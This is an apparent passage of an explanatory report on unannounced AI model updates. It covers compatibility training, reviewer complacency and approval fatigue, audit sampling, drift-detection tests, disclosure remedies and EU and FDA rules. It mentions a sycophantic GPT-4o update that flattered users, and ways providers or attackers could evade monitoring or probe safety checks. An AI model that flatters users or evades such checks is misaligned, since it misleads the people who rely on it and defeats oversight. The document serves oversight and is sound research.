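With a large enough improvement, the player doesn't need to learn the new boundary at all. Accepting everything from the new version beats perfect knowledge of the old one when

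*a₂ > (g × a₁ + c) ÷ (g + c)*

With Marvin's payoffs, that means an accuracy above 96%, and in such cases the objection is right. But the threshold rises with the cost of errors. If missing a liability cap costs a law firm 100 times what a correct summary is worth, the new version would have to be right more than 99.8% of the time.

Even a large improvement can also go to waste unless the user finds out about it. A player who doesn't know about the update to 99% will keep computing the 20 blue squares. In the worst case, this player earns $3.00 on 100 objects, slightly less than with the old Marvin. Accepting everything would earn $3.80.

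These calculations favor the old version in one respect, because they assume that the user knew exactly when it was wrong. A user who had been accepting many of its errors would have less knowledge of that version to lose and would gain more from the update.

### What compatibility costs in accuracy

Providers could reduce the problem by training new versions to keep the old right answers. Standard training doesn't do this. For a yes-or-no question, it typically minimizes the *log loss*:

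*L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]*

Here *y* is 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and *p* is the probability that the new model assigns to yes. The loss grows as the model assigns less probability to the true answer. The formula doesn't include the old version's answers, so an error users have never seen counts the same as one they are used to.

Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call *dissonance*:

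*L꜀ = L + λ × D*

*D = 1(h₁(x) = y) × L*

The expression 1(*h₁(x) = y*) equals 1 if the old version got the example right and 0 if it didn't. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. The new loss is (1 + λ)*L* on examples the old version got right and *L* on the rest. With λ = 1, an error on an example the old version got right counts twice as much as the same error on any other example.

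They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, either on every example or only where the old model was right. Both versions did worse. Imitating the old model on every example pushes the new model to copy its mistakes, and imitating it only where it was right still copies the confidence of a less accurate model.

In their three prediction tasks, raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but raising it further led to larger losses. A developer can therefore avoid some new errors without losing much accuracy, but keeping every old right answer could mean giving up much of the improvement.

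Echterhoff and colleagues developed a method to reduce negative flips in language models. They took a copy of the new model, already trained for a particular task, and trained it further. Where the copy predicted the next word correctly, they trained it to match the new model, and where it was wrong, they trained it to match the old one. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips on the language test from 10.3% to 6.1% of answers and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. The extra accuracy may come from combining what the two models had learned.

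The results were worse when the old model had few correct answers to preserve. Phi 1 solved 3.4% of a set of school math problems, and Phi 1.5 solved 30.0%. The compatibility training reduced Phi 1.5's score to 27.0% and prevented almost no negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues question whether compatibility is worth pursuing in such a case.

Both methods need examples with known right answers, which are hard to collect for everything people ask a general assistant to do. They also work only during training. A change to the system prompt, the router or the thinking budget can turn right answers into wrong ones, but it involves no training step where the provider could penalize the new errors.

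## How does an unannounced change weaken oversight of an assistant's work?

Even a provider that trains for compatibility will release versions with new errors, so someone still has to check the assistant's work. Reviewers can't read everything, and they usually look where errors have turned up before or where a mistake would do the most harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 70.1% of survey respondents paid more attention to an AI agent when its work was important or risky, and 30.8% reviewed its changes step by step. (An *agent* is an assistant that carries out a task itself, for instance by editing files and running commands.)

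A supervisor at the firm who, like the paralegal, checks only the dates will catch the assistant's errors only while they are in the dates. If an update moves the errors to the payment terms, the supervisor will find fewer of them and think the assistant has improved.

### Steady automation and missed failures

Reviewers may also check less closely the longer an assistant behaves predictably. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic monitor looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the monitor detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

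After about 20 minutes, people whose monitor had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose monitor varied in reliability. But when watching for malfunctions was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency, which suggests carelessness. But people with several jobs to do may have given less attention to the one that seemed to need it least, which can be a reasonable choice. A low detection rate doesn't show by itself that they should have looked more often. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, also gives attention the central role. It found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

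Endsley argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum. If it holds for AI assistants, months of good summaries would leave reviewers least prepared when an update arrives. The 1993 experiment doesn't test that directly, because the constant monitor never changed. A sudden run of failures might have made people alert again.

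### How experienced users supervise agents

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on a 2026 study by Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users gave it more freedom but also interrupted it more often. According to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

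Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, since new users are more likely to approve each action in advance. Interrupting may be more efficient, but it works only when the user notices that something is wrong. A user who learned the warning signs from an earlier version may not recognize the new version's mistakes. The product was also improving over the same period, so the figures don't isolate the effect of experience.

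Many users still approve actions one at a time, and they seldom refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers to find out what happens when a request is unsafe. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would never actually run.

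Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Part of the drop could be because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, and Anthropic was using the results to argue for its own product, an automatic check that replaces most permission requests and blocked 89% of the same commands.

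An automatic check doesn't get tired, but the provider can change it too. Anthropic strengthened its check after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied attacks that the check had missed. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The change was a clear improvement overall, but it brought a few losses of the same kind that updates cause in assistants.

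People who carefully review one part of an agent's work may pay little attention to another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

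Developers may therefore miss a change introduced by an update. If a new version starts reading confidential files or sending data to outside services, the finished code may look exactly as it should. Knowing about the danger did not seem to help. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All these figures are self-reported, and a single survey can't show whether developers' habits change after an update.

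### Errors that pass the obvious checks

Reviewers can look in the right place and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, the code had a *silent defect*, which passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functions.

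Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. Better programmers fixed more defects, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

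A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the paper's overall totals imply one more success than these counts include, so the true drop may be smaller. If the pattern is real, an update that causes one obvious failure might make a reviewer check the next answer more carefully, but that extra care might not last past one good answer.

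None of these studies changed an AI assistant partway through and measured whether reviewers caught the new errors. The claim that unannounced changes weaken oversight is therefore an inference from evidence that people check less when nothing seems wrong, approve most of what an agent asks to do, and feel confident even when they have missed defects.

### What a weekly sample can catch

A team can make its checks less dependent on anyone's suspicions by reading a random sample of the work. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 summaries a week, and the team reads 100 of them and raises an alarm if five or more contain an error. If *p* is the share of summaries with an error, then

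*chance of an alarm = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4*

Each term is the chance of finding exactly *k* faulty summaries, and *C*(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* summaries from 100. At an error rate of 2%, the team has a false alarm in about 5% of weeks, or two or three times a year.

An unannounced change then raises the error rate to 6%. The team has a 72% chance of raising the alarm in the first week. Even if it does, about 54 faulty summaries will have gone out among the 900 that nobody read. If the rate rises only to 3%, the chance of an alarm is 18% each week, and the team will wait an average of more than five weeks for one.

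These figures are for reviewers who spot every error in the summaries they read. If reviewers still spot all the old errors but only 40% of the new ones, the team finds errors in 3.6% of the sample instead of 6%, and the chance of an alarm in the first week falls to 29%. The 40% is roughly the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the programming study.

An unannounced change weakens oversight most when it introduces errors in something the team never checks. If reviewers check only the dates and all the new errors are in the payment terms, they will keep finding date errors in about 2% of summaries, as they did before the change.

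| Situation | Chance of an alarm each week | Faulty summaries among the 900 unread |
|---|---|---|
| 2% have errors | 5% | 18 |
| 3% have errors | 18% | 27 |
| 6% have errors | 72% | 54 |
| 6% have errors, and reviewers spot 40% of the new ones | 29% | 54 |
| 6% have errors, but reviewers check only for the old ones | 5% | 54 |

In the last case, the occasional alarm is unrelated to the update, and reading more summaries in the same way would not help. The team would do better to read 20 of the 100 in full. If 4% of summaries had new errors, it would then have a 56% chance of finding at least one in the first week. If the payment terms had always been right until then, one error would be a good reason to look further.

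### Automated tests for changes

Users are poor at noticing moderate changes, but software can send an assistant the same requests repeatedly and compare the answers. The simplest method is to rerun a fixed set of questions with known answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried this with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They compared accuracy question by question, so the test can detect a new version that gets different questions wrong even if its average score is the same.

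Asking a model the same 100 questions every hour would cost about $332 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices used for this estimate. Broader tests cost more. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A fixed set of questions also reveals little about tasks it doesn't include. Answers to algebra questions may show that a model has changed, but not whether it still gets payment terms right.

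*Model equality testing* needs no right answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat each version of a model as a distribution, meaning the full range of answers it might give and how likely each one is. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the old version and the new one, then counts how many positions in each pair of answers contain the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the versions is

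*distance = average match within old answers + average match within new answers − 2 × average match between old and new*

If the assistant hasn't changed, its old answers resemble the new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the distance between the two sets is close to zero. To judge whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester can pool the old and new answers, split them at random many times, and count how often the split gives a distance at least as large.

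With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included storing the model at lower precision and adding a hidden watermark to its text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1, and 11 of the services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published.

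In Gao and colleagues' trials, the method was much weaker at detecting some changes in precision, such as a switch to 16-bit numbers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected reduced precision in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate expected from chance. A difference in wording also doesn't necessarily mean a loss of quality. On a set of programming problems, services whose wording differed more tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate.

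The cheapest method doesn't use the answers at all. Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could choose, and some APIs will return the highest of these as logarithms. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. These fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the test averages them over repeated requests:

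*S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|*

A large *S* indicates a change. To compare the three methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models, some with changes as small as one step of further training. They scored each method on how well it distinguished altered models from originals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

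| Method | Cost of hourly sampling for a year | Score | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 | Quality on tasks outside the set |
| Model equality testing | $146 | 0.67 | Small changes, and some changes in precision |
| Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.92 | Changes that don't affect the first token, and APIs that don't return probabilities |

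The difference between 0.88 and 0.92 is within the margin of error, so the clear advantage of log probabilities is their lower cost. Their main drawback is that only 23% of the model services Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A provider could also recognize the test prompt and treat it differently, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

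Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They set a strict threshold, so they may have missed smaller changes. They had no record of real changes to check their findings against, and none of the providers they contacted confirmed one. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

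Log probabilities can't show what has changed or whether it matters. One suspected change seems to have been a superficial difference in how the service split text into tokens. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest using the method as a cheap first alarm that prompts a more thorough investigation.

All these methods also work only if they test the system that people use. The faults in Claude Code in the spring of 2026 did not affect the API, so tests of the API would have missed them, however sensitive the tests were.

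### Testing an update before relying on it

A company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know whether the model still does that product's work. Published safety evaluations can't settle this, partly because outsiders can't match them to the model in use, as Abraham and Bucknall found. In April 2026, Chishti and colleagues proposed that companies run their own checks in three parts:

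- A *production contract* sets measurable requirements for the model's behavior.
- A *regression suite* groups test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and scores each group separately.
- A *compatibility gate* compares each score with its requirement, and any failure triggers a review.

One example is a programming assistant that must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, produce correctly formatted data every time and commit no security violations. The paralegal's firm could set separate requirements for dates, payment terms and liability caps, then test the assistant on old contracts whose contents it has already verified. If the summaries failed on payment terms, the firm could reword its instructions, switch to another model or have someone read that part of every summary, then run the tests again.

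The requirements are hard to set because an assistant's answers vary by chance. If a gate allows no errors in 100 test answers, an assistant that errs 1% of the time will fail it 63% of the time. If it allows none in 20, an assistant that errs 5% of the time will pass it 36% of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many repetitions are enough.

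Testing can keep an update out only if the company can stay on the old version while it tests. A developer who uses a fixed snapshot can test the next one before switching, although the provider may still change the filters or other software around the model. With a chat app or an alias (a model name that the provider can point to a newer version), the new version is already answering real requests when the tests run. A company that tests every Monday could use a changed assistant for almost a week before finding out.

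The tests can also miss the same errors that reviewers miss. Chishti and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand around failures they expected, and they note that there is no accepted way to judge whether such a set covers enough. If the paralegal's firm built its tests from past complaints, most of the tests would be about dates. Adding randomly chosen contracts and checking every part of their summaries would give the firm some chance of finding errors it had no reason to expect.

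## Which notices and other remedies help users recalibrate?

A company can learn from tests that an assistant has changed, but users still need to know where to look for errors. A provider can help by announcing the change, describing what changed, showing the difference with examples, or letting users keep the old version. None of the experiments described below tested these remedies with a deployed assistant.

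### Announcing that something changed

In *Guideline 18*, Microsoft advises designers of AI products to tell users when a system adds or updates its capabilities, so that users can adjust their expectations. Its example is a fitness tracker that counts steps poorly on hills and stairs until an update fixes the problem. The owner needs to know about the fix to benefit fully from it. Microsoft also warns in the guideline that an update can make a system worse in some areas while improving it overall. It separately advises designers to limit disruptive changes when they update a system's behavior.

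A bare announcement may simply make users more trusting. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people judge whether a simulated AI had identified pictures correctly. Half the participants saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a dog, so participants could tell when the AI was wrong. The rest were obscure animals or invented shapes, so participants could only guess.

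The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, participants saw either no message or one in which the AI apologized, denied its mistakes, promised to do better or reported an update to its model.

On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals while the AI was performing poorly. By the end, people who had read about an update reported about 0.7 points more trust than people who had seen no message. They also trusted the AI more than participants had at the start, although it was no more accurate than it had been then.

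Each message acknowledged the loss of trust and expressed a hope of regaining it, so it was more of an appeal than a neutral notice. The AI also improved sharply after the message, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a notice that came before a decline. Pareek and colleagues compared the messages by stated trust, not by how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Still, one participant said they had "assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements". A paralegal who assumed the same of an updated assistant might check its work less just when new errors appear.

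### Describing what changed

Some AI systems give reasons for their recommendations, and a change in those reasons could alert users to a change in the system. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested how people respond to such changes. Participants judged 30 cases with advice from an AI that highlighted the two features that contributed most to each recommendation, such as a loan applicant's income and credit score. After the 15th case, they learned that the model was getting an update.

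After the update, one group of participants saw the same two features that the old model would have highlighted. In a second group, one of the two was usually different, and in a third, both usually were. All three groups got the same recommendations, so any difference in behavior would have come from the explanations.

In three experiments, changing the AI's explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed it. In one, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about. In the other two, 394 and 412 people judged whether borrowers would default.

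Participants' reported trust did shift in the loan experiments. When both features changed, trust rose by about 0.27 standard deviations if the new ones made more sense to people and fell by about 0.20 if they made less sense, though both margins of error just include zero. The shifts were clearer, at about 0.52 in each direction, among participants who had correctly learned how the old model worked. But fewer than 30% of participants in each experiment had learned this, even though the researchers had built the first 15 cases around three simple patterns. People who never learned how the old version worked can't get much from seeing that the new one works differently.

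Wang and Yin told all participants about the update, so their results don't show whether telling people helps. They also measured overall agreement with the AI, which doesn't separate accepting correct advice from accepting incorrect advice.

A provider could instead describe the change. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, suggests "update cards" that would report a new version's performance, its biases, and changes to its limitations and error boundary. Hatherley also argues that keeping the cards current would be impractical for a system that changes every other day, and that they would give busy users more to read. They would also describe the model in general, which may not help someone decide whether to accept a particular answer. These are arguments rather than experimental findings, but a card that identified new errors by task would at least give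 users information that a bare announcement lacks.

### Showing the difference with examples

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from a study that used a simple computer game. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, analyzed data from 280 people who each coached an agent, a program that moved around a grid collecting colored balls and avoiding lava. For example, the agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and lost 3 for touching lava.

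In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then offered them an updated agent, which it picked from a ready-made set to match as many of their corrections as possible. Solomon and colleagues told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse.

One group got only a text notice, and the new agent took over automatically. The other groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. Depending on the group, they saw the agents on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the agents' scores differed most.

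Some updates lowered the agent's average score across 18 boards. Participants who saw the board with the largest difference made the right choice about these harmful updates 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the board they had corrected.

The corrected board was probably misleading because the system had chosen the new agent to fit the corrections made there. In the group that got only a notice, 74% of updates improved the score on that board, but only 65% improved the average across boards. A provider could mislead users in the same way by demonstrating a fix only on the problem that prompted it. The paralegal, for example, would see that the dates were now right but learn nothing about the missing liability caps.

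Participants were about equally satisfied with both displays, and even rated the corrected board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A provider that chose a notice by user preference could therefore choose the less useful one.

The researchers needed both agents' scores on every board to find the most revealing one. A provider would similarly need contracts with verified summaries to find the most revealing examples. One striking example can also mislead, since a version that is slightly worse on most contracts may be much better on one. Showing the largest improvement with the largest loss would reduce this risk, though the experiment did not test that.

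### Keeping or returning to the old version

Letting users choose a version helps only if they can tell which one suits their work. In the coaching game, most people who saw the corrected board accepted a harmful update they could have refused.

Participants' final agents averaged 9.77 in the group that saw the largest difference, 9.02 in the group that saw a random board and 8.11 in the group that got only a notice. The notice-only group could not refuse updates, so its low score may reflect the lack of a choice, the lack of a demonstration, or both. Solomon and colleagues had no group that could choose without seeing a demonstration.

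Keeping the old version would mainly give the paralegal's firm time to test the new one while finishing urgent work with a familiar assistant. Comparing the two without guidance may not be enough, since users of the Civil War photo site formed conflicting theories even when they could see both versions.

The old version also keeps its errors, costs money to run and eventually disappears. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10, 143 days later. How long a firm has to test can therefore depend on which company it buys access from. Going back to the old weights also won't undo changes to the filters or the router.

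### A notice the paralegal could use

A useful notice would combine several of these remedies. This one is invented, including its test results:

> Contract summaries changed on November 16, 2026. We tested the old and new versions on 400 contracts, including 100 longer than 40 pages. The new version is better at dates, with a wrong date in 2 of 400 summaries, compared with 48 for the old one. It is worse at liability caps in contracts longer than 40 pages. It left out the cap in 9 of 100 summaries, compared with 1 for the old version, so we recommend checking these caps yourself. For example, clause 31 of a 62-page supply contract limits liability to $2 million. The old summary included the limit, but the new one lists the supplier's obligations and omits it. We found no difference in party names or payment terms, where neither version made an error in 400 summaries. You can switch back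 to the old version until January 15, 2027.

A typical release note might read, "Contract summaries are now faster, clearer and easier to scan." Even if that were entirely true, the paralegal could keep checking dates and passing on summaries that omit a liability cap. From the fuller notice, the paralegal learns which habit to drop and which to start. In the earlier updating example, a user who knew about a change could discount the whole old record. The fuller notice also identifies which part of that record no longer applies.

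The claim that something has not changed needs the most care, because finding no errors in 400 summaries is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%. The notice therefore gives the number of contracts tested and uses the phrase "no difference found" rather than a promise that nothing changed.

The company that trained the model probably couldn't write this notice, because it doesn't know which contracts its customers handle. The company that makes the contract tool could, but only if it learned about the change early enough to test it.

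Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe three reasons users may lack the information they need: nobody has recorded it, it exists but users can't get to it in time (perhaps because it is buried in technical documentation), or it reaches them in a form they can't use. The paralegal could face the second problem with a developer's changelog and the third with a vague release note.

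### Showing a switch during a conversation

The paralegal can't tell from a dated notice which model wrote a particular summary if a router can switch models between messages. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored disclosed in API responses how they had routed a request. Anthropic's later notices about fallbacks to another model are an improvement.

A good indicator would name the model on each answer, because a label at the top of the conversation could be wrong for a single message. The name should stay with a summary when someone saves or forwards it, so that a colleague can see which model wrote it. When the model has been switched, the indicator should also give a general reason, such as a safety filter or heavy demand, and show whether the switch applies to one answer or to the rest of the conversation. Users should get the same information about a cut in the thinking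 budget.

A model's name alone would mean little to most users. The paralegal needs to know whether the firm has tested that model on contract summaries, and the contract tool could show this next to the name.

Users would soon stop noticing frequent warnings. A small label could appear on every answer, with a more prominent alert only when the assistant switches to a model that the firm hasn't tested or that did worse on the task. Some users would still miss the alert, as some pilots missed the loss of the glideslope.

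### The case against announcing everything

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that announcing every change would overload users with information they don't need. The paralegal would probably read none of 100 notices a year if only three concerned contract summaries. A provider can avoid this by logging every change publicly and alerting users only to those likely to affect their work.

Notices can also make users suspicious when nothing relevant has changed. After reading about an update, the paralegal may treat the next chance error as proof that the assistant has got worse. Hatherley describes a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when advice on protective equipment in hospitals changed often and without clear reasons, causing confusion and distrust among doctors. The lack of clear reasons was part of the problem, so the example supports explaining changes more than hiding them.

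Hatherley also considers whether it is unfair to expect formal notice when an AI system changes, given that human experts change their advice without it. A colleague can usually explain why today's answer differs from last month's, and one person's change of mind affects far fewer decisions than an update to a widely used system.

Safeguards are harder to disclose because, as with Claude Fable 5, visible ones are easier to probe. A provider can reveal that a different model answered without explaining exactly why, but an attacker can still infer that the attempt failed. The provider could also wait a few weeks before publishing details of a new filter, and may have fixed the obvious weaknesses by then. Waiting doesn't help legitimate users whose answers have already changed, so they still need some sign when the change happens.

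A duty to give notice could also slow urgent repairs. For example, waiting for a carefully tested notice would have delayed OpenAI's first fix for the sycophantic GPT-4o. A rule could allow urgent fixes immediately and require a notice within a day or two.

A provider can't announce effects it doesn't know about. Mohanty and colleagues point out that exhaustive testing can become impractical when AI is part of specialized work, which often leads to silent or barely explained updates. OpenAI could not have warned users about the goblins in advance. But a provider usually knows when it made a change and which component it altered, and it can list the tasks it tested and add new errors to the notice as people find them. Even a notice that reads "We have not tested this version on contracts" would give the paralegal a reason to check more.

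Ferrario and Hatherley propose using thresholds to decide which changes to announce. A change that takes a system outside its permitted limits would trigger escalation. A change within those limits would lead to a notice only if it were large enough to affect how people rely on the system or oversee it. The notice could vary between groups, such as clinicians and auditors.

Whether a provider announces a change can depend as much on which error rate it measures as on the threshold it sets. Suppose a tenth of a firm's contracts are longer than 40 pages, and the share of their summaries that omit the liability cap rises from 1% to 9%. This raises the overall error rate by only 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 percentage points, so a provider that announced only changes of two points or more in that rate would not mention it. If the provider measured long contracts separately, it would find an increase of eight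 points.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty. They leave the exact thresholds open and give numbers only as illustrations.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in what the model refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
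| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts that differ from earlier answers by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, filters, search, router, tools, thinking budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Record and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger would cover several of the incidents described earlier, including the lower default effort in Claude Code, the instruction to keep its responses short and the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. It would not cover the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had changed the model itself. The drift trigger could have caught that update, but only if the prompts gave the model a chance to flatter people. Only the drift trigger could have caught the 2025 bugs in Claude, because Anthropic could not disclose bugs it did not know about.

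The triggers also have weaknesses. Like the automated tests, the drift trigger could respond to a friendlier tone but not to a missing clause in a few long contracts. Component disclosures could be too frequent and too vague. From "system prompt revised", the paralegal learns that something changed but not what to check.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could keep a model's answers to the test prompts steady while its other answers drift. Changing the prompts regularly, or giving secret ones to qualified outsiders, would make this harder but not impossible. They also expect providers to resist the cost and the greater exposure to audits. The scheme fits hosted models best, because anyone who downloads an open model can alter it without the original developer knowing.

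Because many providers' terms restrict benchmarking, Abraham and Bucknall also recommend legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Even with that protection, most of the information would go to regulators and developers, and someone would still have to turn it into a notice that ordinary users can act on.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Article 13 requires providers of these systems to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and any changes planned at the time of its first assessment. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limitations, stay alert to over-reliance and override its output.

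Under the EU AI Act, an unplanned change is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose, and the system then needs a new assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many changes don't meet this definition but still affect how people should rely on a system. They consider the Act too coarse to solve this problem alone.

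The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties in uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. An assistant that summarizes contracts for a law firm would probably not be high-risk in any case. Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on those models, but not for those companies' users.

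Consumers have a more direct right to notice under Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770, which covers digital services supplied over a period of time. Member states apply it through national law to contracts made since January 1, 2022. If a change goes beyond what is needed to keep the service in line with the contract and the law, the company may make it only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. The company must also inform the consumer clearly and may not charge extra.

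If the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must explain the change reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep. The consumer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. This right does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still meets the legal requirements. The article doesn't settle how to judge an update that helps with one task and harms another, and it protects consumers, not a law firm buying software for its staff.

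The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance in December 2024 on planned changes to medical devices with AI software. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and introduce them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

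In nonbinding guidance, the FDA recommends that the plan also explain how users will learn about updates. Such planning is easier for a medical device with a narrow purpose than for a general assistant, whose provider can't list every task an update might affect.
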